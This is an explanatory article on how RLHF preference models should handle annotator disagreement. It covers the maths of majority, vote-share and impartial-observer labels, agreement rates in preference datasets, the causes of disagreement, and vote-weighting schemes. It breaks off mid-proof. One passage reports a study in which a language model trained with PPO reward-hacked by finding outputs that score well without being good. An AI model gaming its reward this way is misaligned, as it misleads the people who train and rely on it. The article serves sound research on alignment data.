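# When annotators disagree, should a preference model learn the majority view, the spread of views, or an impartial observer's verdict?

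## What are the three things a preference model could learn from annotators who disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers is better. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Today it is one part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's first training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its main effect is on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers still pay people for this work. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection".

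Annotators often disagree, so a developer who wants one training label for each comparison has to decide whether it should represent the answer most annotators chose, how their choices were divided, or the conclusion an impartial person would reach after hearing all their views.

### From comparisons to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF in four steps. In the first, annotators compare outputs on some criterion, such as helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer.

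If several annotators have judged the same pair, the developers next combine their judgements, for instance by majority rule. Then they fit a preference model, which can score any output, including outputs no annotator has seen. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that score well. (In this last role, the preference model is also called a reward model.) Disagreement is settled or lost when the judgements are combined, and the later steps use only the resulting label.

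The preference model is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for a small component that outputs a single number. To get from two such numbers to a prediction about people, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has some positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Write the strengths as e^r(A) and e^r(B), where r is the score, and this becomes:

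P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding a hundred to both scores doesn't change it, and a score of 7 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

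Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the annotators' choices look likely. For one comparison, the standard loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

It is large when the model gives the chosen answer a poor chance of winning, and it sinks towards zero as that chance approaches 1. The label can also be a probability q that A is better, a soft label, and then the loss weighs both outcomes. With d for the gap r(A) − r(B):

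loss = −[q ln σ(d) + (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d))]

Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary loss. The slope of this expression in d is σ(d) − q, so the minimum is where σ(d) = q, or d = ln(q/(1 − q)). An unconstrained fit therefore moves the predicted win probability until it equals the label. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the training similarly, as adjusting the model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

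### Six votes for A, four for B

Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B to the same prompt. Six choose A and four choose B.

Under the majority target the label is A, so q = 1 and the formula for the best gap has no finite answer. The loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.405, 0.105 at 2.197 and 0.007 at 5, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that this can cause large errors when data is scarce. In their example, one option is truly better than two others, but the dataset compares it with one of those two only once. That single vote has a 27% chance of going the wrong way, and if it does, a full fit puts the worse option infinitely far ahead.

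Real training stops well short of infinity because developers commonly make only one pass through the data, as Lambert notes, and the same parameters must also fit thousands of other comparisons. Predicted probabilities can still converge to 1, which *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. A 6–4 split also produces the same majority label as a unanimous vote.

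The distribution target preserves the split among annotators. In its simplest form, the label is the share of annotators who chose A, which is how *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines its soft labels. Here q = 0.6 and the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, a modest lead for A. More ambitious versions keep viewpoints separate instead of pooling them into one share. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats the problem as one of voting, describes majority labels and soft labels as the two usual ways of combining annotators' judgments.

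The majority label loses the four dissenting votes because it collapses ten votes into one, not because it is all-or-nothing. Almost everyone trains on pairs that carry only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, as Lambert notes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. If a developer enters the ten votes as ten separate pairs, six one way and four the other, their losses add up to ten times the soft-label loss at q = 0.6. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) likewise shows, for image labels, that training on sampled single votes has the same expected objective as training on the soft label.

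Both of these targets use only the votes. An impartial observer's verdict can also take the annotators' reasons into account. Suppose answer A gives the wrong date for an event. The four annotators who chose B pointed this out in their comments, while the six who chose A wrote that it was clearer and didn't mention the date. An impartial observer who reads all ten comments can look up the date and see that the four are right. The observer might put 0.9 on B, rather than 1, because clarity also counts for something.

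With the observer target, the label is what an impartial observer would conclude after seeing the annotators' judgements and reasons. The chance that A is better is now 0.1, so the best gap is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197, a large lead for B. The 0.9 probability that B is better is the observer's judgement rather than the result of a formula. An observer who said 0.8 would imply a gap of 1.386 in B's favour, and one who said 0.95 would imply a gap of 2.944. All these observers favour B, even though the votes favour A.

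Coyne allows that Condorcet-style reasoning may justify an all-or-nothing label on matters of fact. If each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. The running example breaks both conditions. The six all missed the same thing, probably because they were all reading for clarity. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* mentions weighting annotators by their estimated reliability, which might produce the right label here if the four had a better record. But that would be indirect, since it relies on how the four did on other questions when their comments already contain the evidence on this one.

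### The same split over length and tone

In a variation on this example, both answers are accurate. A is longer and warmer, B is short and rather dry, and the annotators again split six to four. The six who prefer A write that they like a fuller answer, while the four who prefer B write that A goes on too long.

The observer learns very little from reading all of this, because nobody has overlooked anything and no comment gives a member of the other camp a reason to switch. Moving the label towards B would replace the annotators' taste with the observer's own, and moving it up to 1 would treat four people's preference for short answers as a mistake. If the question is which answer a person from this group would prefer, 0.6 is already the best simple estimate, and the observer has no obvious reason to change it. At most, a cautious observer might move it slightly towards 0.5, because ten votes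 are a small sample. Coyne reaches a similar view about community standards, where the share works better than a single yes or no because the developers are trying to estimate the spread of opinion.

So the votes are identical in both versions of the case, but the observer's label matches the distribution target in one and contradicts it in the other. No rule that uses only the vote counts from this comparison can tell the two versions apart. The main attraction of the observer target is that it can, but this makes it expensive because people have to collect reasons and judge them.

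The idea of an impartial observer comes from expert elicitation and ideal observer ethics. Expert elicitation turns specialists' judgements into probabilities. In one protocol, SHELF, a panel states what a "rational impartial observer" would believe. Ideal observer ethics is a family of theories in which the reactions of a hypothetical informed and impartial judge determine or indicate what is right.

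In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan asks of a combined forecast, "Whose probability distribution is this?" He answers that an average of several experts' distributions is not the belief of any individual. The same is true of the 0.6, since six people chose A and four chose B, but perhaps none of them was 60% confident in either answer. The figure is a good description of the group, and becomes doubtful only when a developer reads it as a degree of belief about which answer is better. In the wrong-date case, that reading would be a mistake.

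### What the language model does with the label

A gap of 0.405 or −2.197 matters at the last step of RLHF, where the developers optimise the language model against the score. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may drift a long way and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better.

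For a fixed set of possible answers this objective has an exact solution, which Zhu and colleagues write out. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(λr), where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. It follows that training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(λd). If the two answers start out equally likely, the running example gives these figures:

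| Target | Label: chance that A is better | Score gap, A minus B | Odds of A to B, λ = 1 | Odds of A to B, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, either version | 1 | no upper limit | no upper limit | no upper limit |
| Distribution, either version | 0.6 | 0.405 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| Observer, A has a wrong date | 0.1 | −2.197 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 59,049 |
| Observer, length and tone only | 0.6 | 0.405 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |

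The arithmetic is idealised, since a real language model chooses among countless answers and real training never reaches the exact optimum, but two results carry over. First, optimisation magnifies whatever lead the label creates. At λ = 5, the model chooses an answer that 60% of annotators preferred over its rival 88% of the time. Second, in the wrong-date case, both vote-based targets make the wrong answer more likely than it was before training.

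The damage can spread beyond that one prompt because a preference model generalises. As Lambert stresses in the lecture, its single number has to reflect honesty, tone, length and much else at once. If enough labels rank a clear answer with a mistake above a duller but correct one, the score may come to reward clarity at the expense of accuracy wherever the two conflict.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice of label matters at this stage. Fang and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to majority labels and another to vote shares from the same comparisons, and the vote shares gave smaller score gaps, as the formula predicts. They then used each to improve a small Llama model, with a larger reward model as the judge of true quality. When the preference models only had to pick the best of several finished answers, the two did about equally well. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement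 learning algorithm, the majority version degraded quickly. The researchers attributed this to reward hacking, in which the language model finds outputs that score well without being good. On RewardBench, a common test of preference models, the majority version had nevertheless been more accurate, at 75.9% against 71.7%. The experiment used a single small language model, and the judge of quality was itself a preference model, so it is better evidence that the label matters under optimisation than that vote shares are the right label.

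## How much do annotators disagree, and why?

The ten annotators in the running example split six to four. In the preference datasets that researchers have measured, two annotators judging the same pair of answers typically disagree 20% to 40% of the time.

The usual statistic is pairwise agreement, the chance that two annotators who saw the same comparison chose the same answer. If a share p of a large group prefers A, two members picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a 60–40 split that is 52%, barely above the 50% expected if everyone answered at random. Different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average. A dataset has 73% agreement if every comparison divides people 84 to 16, but also if people are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest.

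### Agreement rates since 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on training a model to write summaries, reports that the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (±4 points). The paid labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on the same items. Agreement rates ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the most common answer among three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Random mistakes would produce this improvement, because they tend to cancel out in a vote.

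Two years later, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The labellers who produced its training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have increased agreement.

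*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure for Anthropic, with average agreement of about 63% between the company's researchers and its crowd workers. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not filter on agreement. The 63% measures agreement between two different groups, so it is not quite comparable to OpenAI's 72.6%.

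Recent rates are not very different. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents in situations involving private information, and its annotators agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time. But raw percentages can mislead. The annotators agreed nearly as often, 75.8% of the time, on whether a response omitted something it should have included. They marked only 16.5% of responses as having such an omission, though, and two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree 0.165² + 0.835² = 72% of the time.

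Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *PrivacyAlign*, κ is 0.606 for preferences and 0.120 for omissions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend chance-corrected scores like κ over raw percentages, but they also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They describe a study in which UCLA researchers wrote such strict rules for classifying television violence that coders agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series.

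Agreement can be much lower when people score single answers. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed 900 assistant responses, with about five assessments per response. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320 on α, another chance-corrected measure, so one person's score seems to be a rough guide to what the group thinks. The language model o3 agreed more closely with the average human score, at 0.583.

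In *BabelSafe* (2026), as in OpenAI's summaries, agreement depends heavily on which items the researchers choose, although *BabelSafe* measures agreement on safety labels and not preferences. Ten annotators judged each sampled item in each of 13 language settings, and *BabelSafe* compared their answers with a language model's safety labels. Individuals matched the model's label 88.1% of the time on simple queries and 72.6% on responses that the researchers had deliberately placed near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

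For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank answers to value-sensitive prompts and to rate or write criteria for a good answer. They turned the criteria into a score and tested it on new answers with a mix of old and new participants. The score matched the crowd's average ordering on about 75% of pairs, but predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time.

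### Ten reasons for a split

Agreement rates don't show why annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been public only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, and four annotators judged each one, marking which response was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, with three to five annotators scoring each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Most of the prompts came from real users.

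The researchers called a comparison diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding cases where everyone had only a slight preference or none. 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. A version of κ that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the comparisons with high disagreement, so the data developers trained on understated how much NVIDIA's annotators disagreed.

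To find causes, the researchers drew up a list from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset. Three of them then applied it independently to 50 more from each. The list has ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | What annotators split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
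| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether safety concerns justify holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
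| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Annotation error | Errors and broken output | Mistakes that some missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

One comparison can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. The shares depend on the prompts, which explains the zeros for HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, and these lead to disagreements about refusing.

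Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and the interpretation of an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of it. That is plausible, but the researchers assigned the causes by reading each comparison themselves. When one response about a gold or silver necklace has 356 words and the other has 53, length is the obvious explanation, but a reader can't be sure that it affected the votes. The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a κ of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The error category also combines annotators who overlooked a mistake with annotators who saw it and didn't much mind.

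### Reward models don't notice the split

In the same work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested what a Bradley–Terry reward model does with contested comparisons. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every individual vote, starting each time from a Llama model with eight billion parameters. On about 500 unseen comparisons from each dataset, they recorded the win probability that the model gave to whichever answer it scored higher. The averages were:

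| Annotators on the test comparison | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agree on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverge, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

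On MultiPref, the majority-trained model's predictions were slightly more decisive when annotators disagreed than when they agreed. A win probability of 0.798 corresponds to a score gap of 1.37, more than three times the 0.405 gap for a 6–4 split. On HelpSteer2, its predictions were slightly less decisive when annotators disagreed.

More surprisingly, training on all the votes didn't fix this. It shrank the gaps for agreed and divided comparisons by similar amounts. The earlier formula, in which the best gap reproduces the vote share, applies to comparisons whose votes the model was trained on. For a new comparison, the model has to predict from the text alone that people will split, and these models couldn't. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen divided comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5,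 and the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489.

Some of the information is in the text, however. A reward model that predicts both a mean and a variance for each answer reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy. Another that predicts the whole set of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These results are modest, but they suggest that the single score was part of the problem.

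A language model acting as judge was similarly insensitive to disagreement. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of comparisons where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked one somewhat less often when they diverged (57.3% against 64.6%). When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

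### Votes with no preference behind them

So far we have treated each vote as evidence of what the annotator prefers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is always true. They draw on survey research to place annotators' responses on a spectrum.

Non-attitudes are at one end of the spectrum. They are answers from people who have no opinion but reply because someone asked. In a 1964 study, Converse put the same political questions to the same people months apart and found that many answered almost at random. Constructed preferences are further along, and people assemble them on the spot from whatever strikes them. These carry some information, but a change of wording can reverse them, as when people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Genuine preferences are at the other end. They stay stable over time and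 across wordings, and they fit the person's other attitudes and actual choices. Measurement artefacts are a separate category, where the annotator misread the answer or misunderstood the task.

To measure how often people are inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. Most preference datasets have no such repeats, but the researchers found some in PRISM, the source of the South African president example, and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. They used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

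In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The paper reports two incompatible figures for PRISM: 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in the main results, and 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. The larger figure fits better with the paper's finding that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Inconsistency is not rare under either figure, but the 20% is not a settled estimate.

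The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different ratings to an identical prompt and response from the same model. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. One annotator rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one can read that answer as balanced or as evasive.

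These 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes (25 cases) doesn't directly measure the share of non-attitudes in PRISM. The classification also depends on the content being rated. A large swing in ratings of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because the researchers think nobody could have a real preference about one. But PRISM's ratings come from whole conversations, so the same greeting may have appeared in different contexts.

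PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and on these, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. That rate ranged from 5% for a pair about Goldman Sachs to 24% for a pair about overriding a reactor's boron controls. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request for steps to override the controls and 0 to an equivalent request with other technical terms. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other, and 7.9% of paired ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and a reasonable annotator could disagree with some of those decisions.

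### What happens when inconsistent annotators leave

The best-known result of Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated:

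inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance for random groups of the same annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators came out below 1.

The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm rating was above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the label flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts produce the headline figure of 18.6%. That figure would match 17 flips out of about 91 prompts, or the two counts combined, 28, out of about 150. If the second calculation is the source, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped about 11% of labels. The experiment also removed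 half of the annotators, although the paper's discussion describes removing "only the most inconsistent".

The inconsistent annotators were more permissive. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and across annotators the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The direction of the effect matters more than its exact size, because random errors spread evenly around a shared view wouldn't create this difference, and adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

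But the ratio measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether the person changes their mind about the same prompt. Suppose one annotator considers everything about privacy dangerous, while another considers most such questions harmless and a few terrible. The second will tend to have a higher ratio and a lower average, and may be the more careful judge. A developer who filters on this ratio could remove a permissive point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

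Age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms annotators. This suggests that a developer would have difficulty using these traits to screen for inconsistency in advance.

### Backgrounds and values

Annotators' backgrounds may predict what they prefer even if they don't predict who is inconsistent. The largest study of this question is Meta's *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). YouGov, a polling company, recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for the study.

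Every participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, with four responses to each. One response was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers had chosen the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. For most prompts, the scale was one of two derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values.

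Preferences varied widely within every country, and the spread was similar in all five. On everyday prompts, a person's nationality therefore did little to predict where they stood on these two scales. Countries did differ in how often people picked the default answer, from 61% of the time in the United States to 35% in India.

It is less certain how much of the spread reflects stable values. The main analysis leaves out default choices. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two scales and chose the default for roughly 61% of them, which leaves five or six informative answers, or fewer than three per scale if the prompts divided evenly. With so few answers, someone who picked at random among the three remaining responses would often score well away from the middle. The scores also come from the choices they are supposed to explain. A stronger test would measure people's values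 separately and see whether those values predict their choices.

The second half of the study suggests that ordinary datasets hide disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues put the same prompts to 21 language models, and in English nearly all the answers were secular and self-expressive. They matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, the set contained no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one, in 60–80% of cases. If all the candidates share one outlook, annotators who would have preferred another can only choose on style, so the agreement rate is no evidence of what they value.

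### Error, missing context, taste and conflict of values

These studies point to four causes of disagreement that a developer would want to handle differently.

An error is a vote that the annotator wouldn't stand by after a careful second look. The six people who missed the wrong date in the running example made errors. A vote based on misreading a response is also an error. Non-attitudes count too, because the vote suggests a view that the annotator doesn't have.

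When the prompt or the annotation instructions leave out context, annotators fill the gap in different ways. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server and the other starts acting like it. Annotators who knew what the user wanted might well agree on which is better. Annotators can also interpret the task itself differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

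When annotators disagree over taste, they understand the task the same way but prefer different things, such as a different length or tone.

A conflict of values is a disagreement about what the model ought to do, including for other people. In MultiPref, one model answers a question about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically by listing some, while another replies that there are none. In Hitzig and colleagues' data, one criterion for answering a question on universal basic income is that the response should take a clear, one-sided stance, and another is that it should give arguments on both sides. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier study with the same participants, compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's published rules for model behaviour. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content,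 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

As with the two versions of the running example, vote counts can't separate these causes. Repeating questions helps detect errors, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds only about 5% to the cost of annotation. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, so repetition doesn't detect missing context. It can't distinguish taste from values either, since both can be stable.

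In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time about which response was more helpful and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to arise when people weigh helpfulness against safety. That looks like a conflict of values, though it could also be missing context if nobody told the workers how to weigh the two.

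Annotators' written reasons are the most promising evidence of why they disagree. The dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built after their survey has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, and the annotators explained their choice in 44% of all its comparisons. A comment can expose an error, as in the wrong-date example. It can also reveal missing context, as when an annotator writes "too long for a quick question", which rests on an assumption about the user. But a comment may also be a rationalisation of a choice the annotator had already made.

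Even then, taste and values will probably be hard to tell apart. A person who wants an answer to present both sides may enjoy balanced writing, or may believe that an AI system shouldn't steer people's politics. The diverging comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also have about 1.6 causes each on average, so many of them don't fit a single category. A long answer with a wrong date can lose one annotator's vote because of its length and another's because of the date.

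## What does a single score do with conflicting votes?

When a comparison has a right answer, there is a good case for going with the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet made it in 1785. Suppose that five annotators each have a 70% chance of choosing the better answer, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

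So the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 11 annotators the figure is 92.2%, with 25 it is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each annotator is right less than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

The weak point is the assumption that votes are independent. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence and have learned to interpret it the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls these influences common causes and notes that they usually push votes in the same direction.

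Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time on five comparisons out of six. On the sixth, something misleads nearly everyone, such as a confident tone or a date that few people would check, and each annotator is right only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is still 70%, but five annotators now produce a correct majority only 79.5% of the time. Adding more annotators can't raise that above 83.3%, because a large crowd gets all the misleading comparisons wrong. That limit is slightly below the 83.7% that five independent annotators would reach with the same average accuracy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the Condorcet jury theorem that allows for shared influences, with the more modest conclusion that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

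Narrowing the question does not easily make the original theorem apply. A developer could look only at comparisons where one answer hides a factual error. This would hold constant much of what influences the annotators jointly, making independence more plausible. But the annotators may well be right less than half the time on those comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions.

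The theorem also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the votes, so it doesn't justify treating a 60% share of votes as 100% when annotators differ only over length and tone.

### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

A plain majority vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information if some annotators are more accurate than others. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better before the vote. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A, and two, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. If A is better, the chance of seeing these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first number is four times the second, so the probability that A is better is 0.8.

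An observer who knew these records should therefore side with the minority. A vote from someone with accuracy p has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the same formula that turned labels into score gaps earlier, so a vote from someone who guesses has a weight of zero. The weight is 2.197 for the 90% annotator and 0.405 for each 60% annotator, so it would take six of the 60% annotators to outweigh the 90% one.

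Developers seldom know these accuracies, since most comparisons come without an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate them from the votes alone. The calculation can start by treating the majority's choice as correct on every comparison and measuring how often each annotator agrees with it. It then recalculates the probability that each choice is correct, giving more weight to annotators who look accurate, and uses those probabilities to re-estimate everyone's accuracy. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle. The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, which is a table of how often they give each label when each label is true. This can reveal a bias, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models, estimating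 the confusion matrices together with a hidden "true preference" for each comparison.

The standard version assumes that annotators make errors independently, given the true answer, so shared errors can mislead it just as they mislead a majority. Suppose the ten annotators in the wrong-date example judge hundreds of pairs, and the same six always read for clarity while the other four check facts. The six outvote the four whenever clarity and accuracy conflict. If such conflicts are common, the calculation will start by rating the six as accurate and the four as unreliable, and later rounds may reinforce those ratings. A developer would need some expert-checked comparisons to correct them.

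Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's part of the reward model's loss by a reliability score, based on how stable their answers are over time, under rewording and under reordering. This would reduce the influence of non-attitudes, but it wouldn't help with the wrong date, because a person who never checks dates will miss the error consistently. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* addresses this more directly by adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match what they really value, given what they know. The resulting preference models put more weight on factual accuracy.

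*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty: annotators want different things, so preference data has no true label to measure their accuracy against. In a dispute over taste or values, "reliability" measures how often an annotator agrees with the others, and weighting votes by it gives the majority even more influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* says annotators conflict most on controversial and subjective topics, where its assumption of a single true preference is hardest to defend.

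### Fitting one score is a voting rule

Much preference training uses no such weights. Developers pool the votes in one dataset and fit a single score to all of them. This statistical fit also acts as a voting rule, because it combines conflicting votes into one ranking.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses conflicting votes in terms of hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the preference model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion they were applying and a passing lapse of attention. Since the model must give each answer the same score whoever is judging, fitting it combines all these contexts. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, the combined score ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the average probability that annotators prefer an answer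 to the alternatives. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

The ideal conditions require every answer to have its own score, free to take any value, whereas in a real preference model all the scores depend on the same parameters. They also require unlimited votes and pairs drawn uniformly at random from all possible pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the uniform sampling condition by letting some answers come up more often than others, as long as the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. The Borda score then gives more weight to the rivals that come up more often.

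The proof is short. An answer y takes part in many comparisons, and at the best fit the slopes of their losses (each the predicted win probability minus the vote share) must add up to zero. Therefore:

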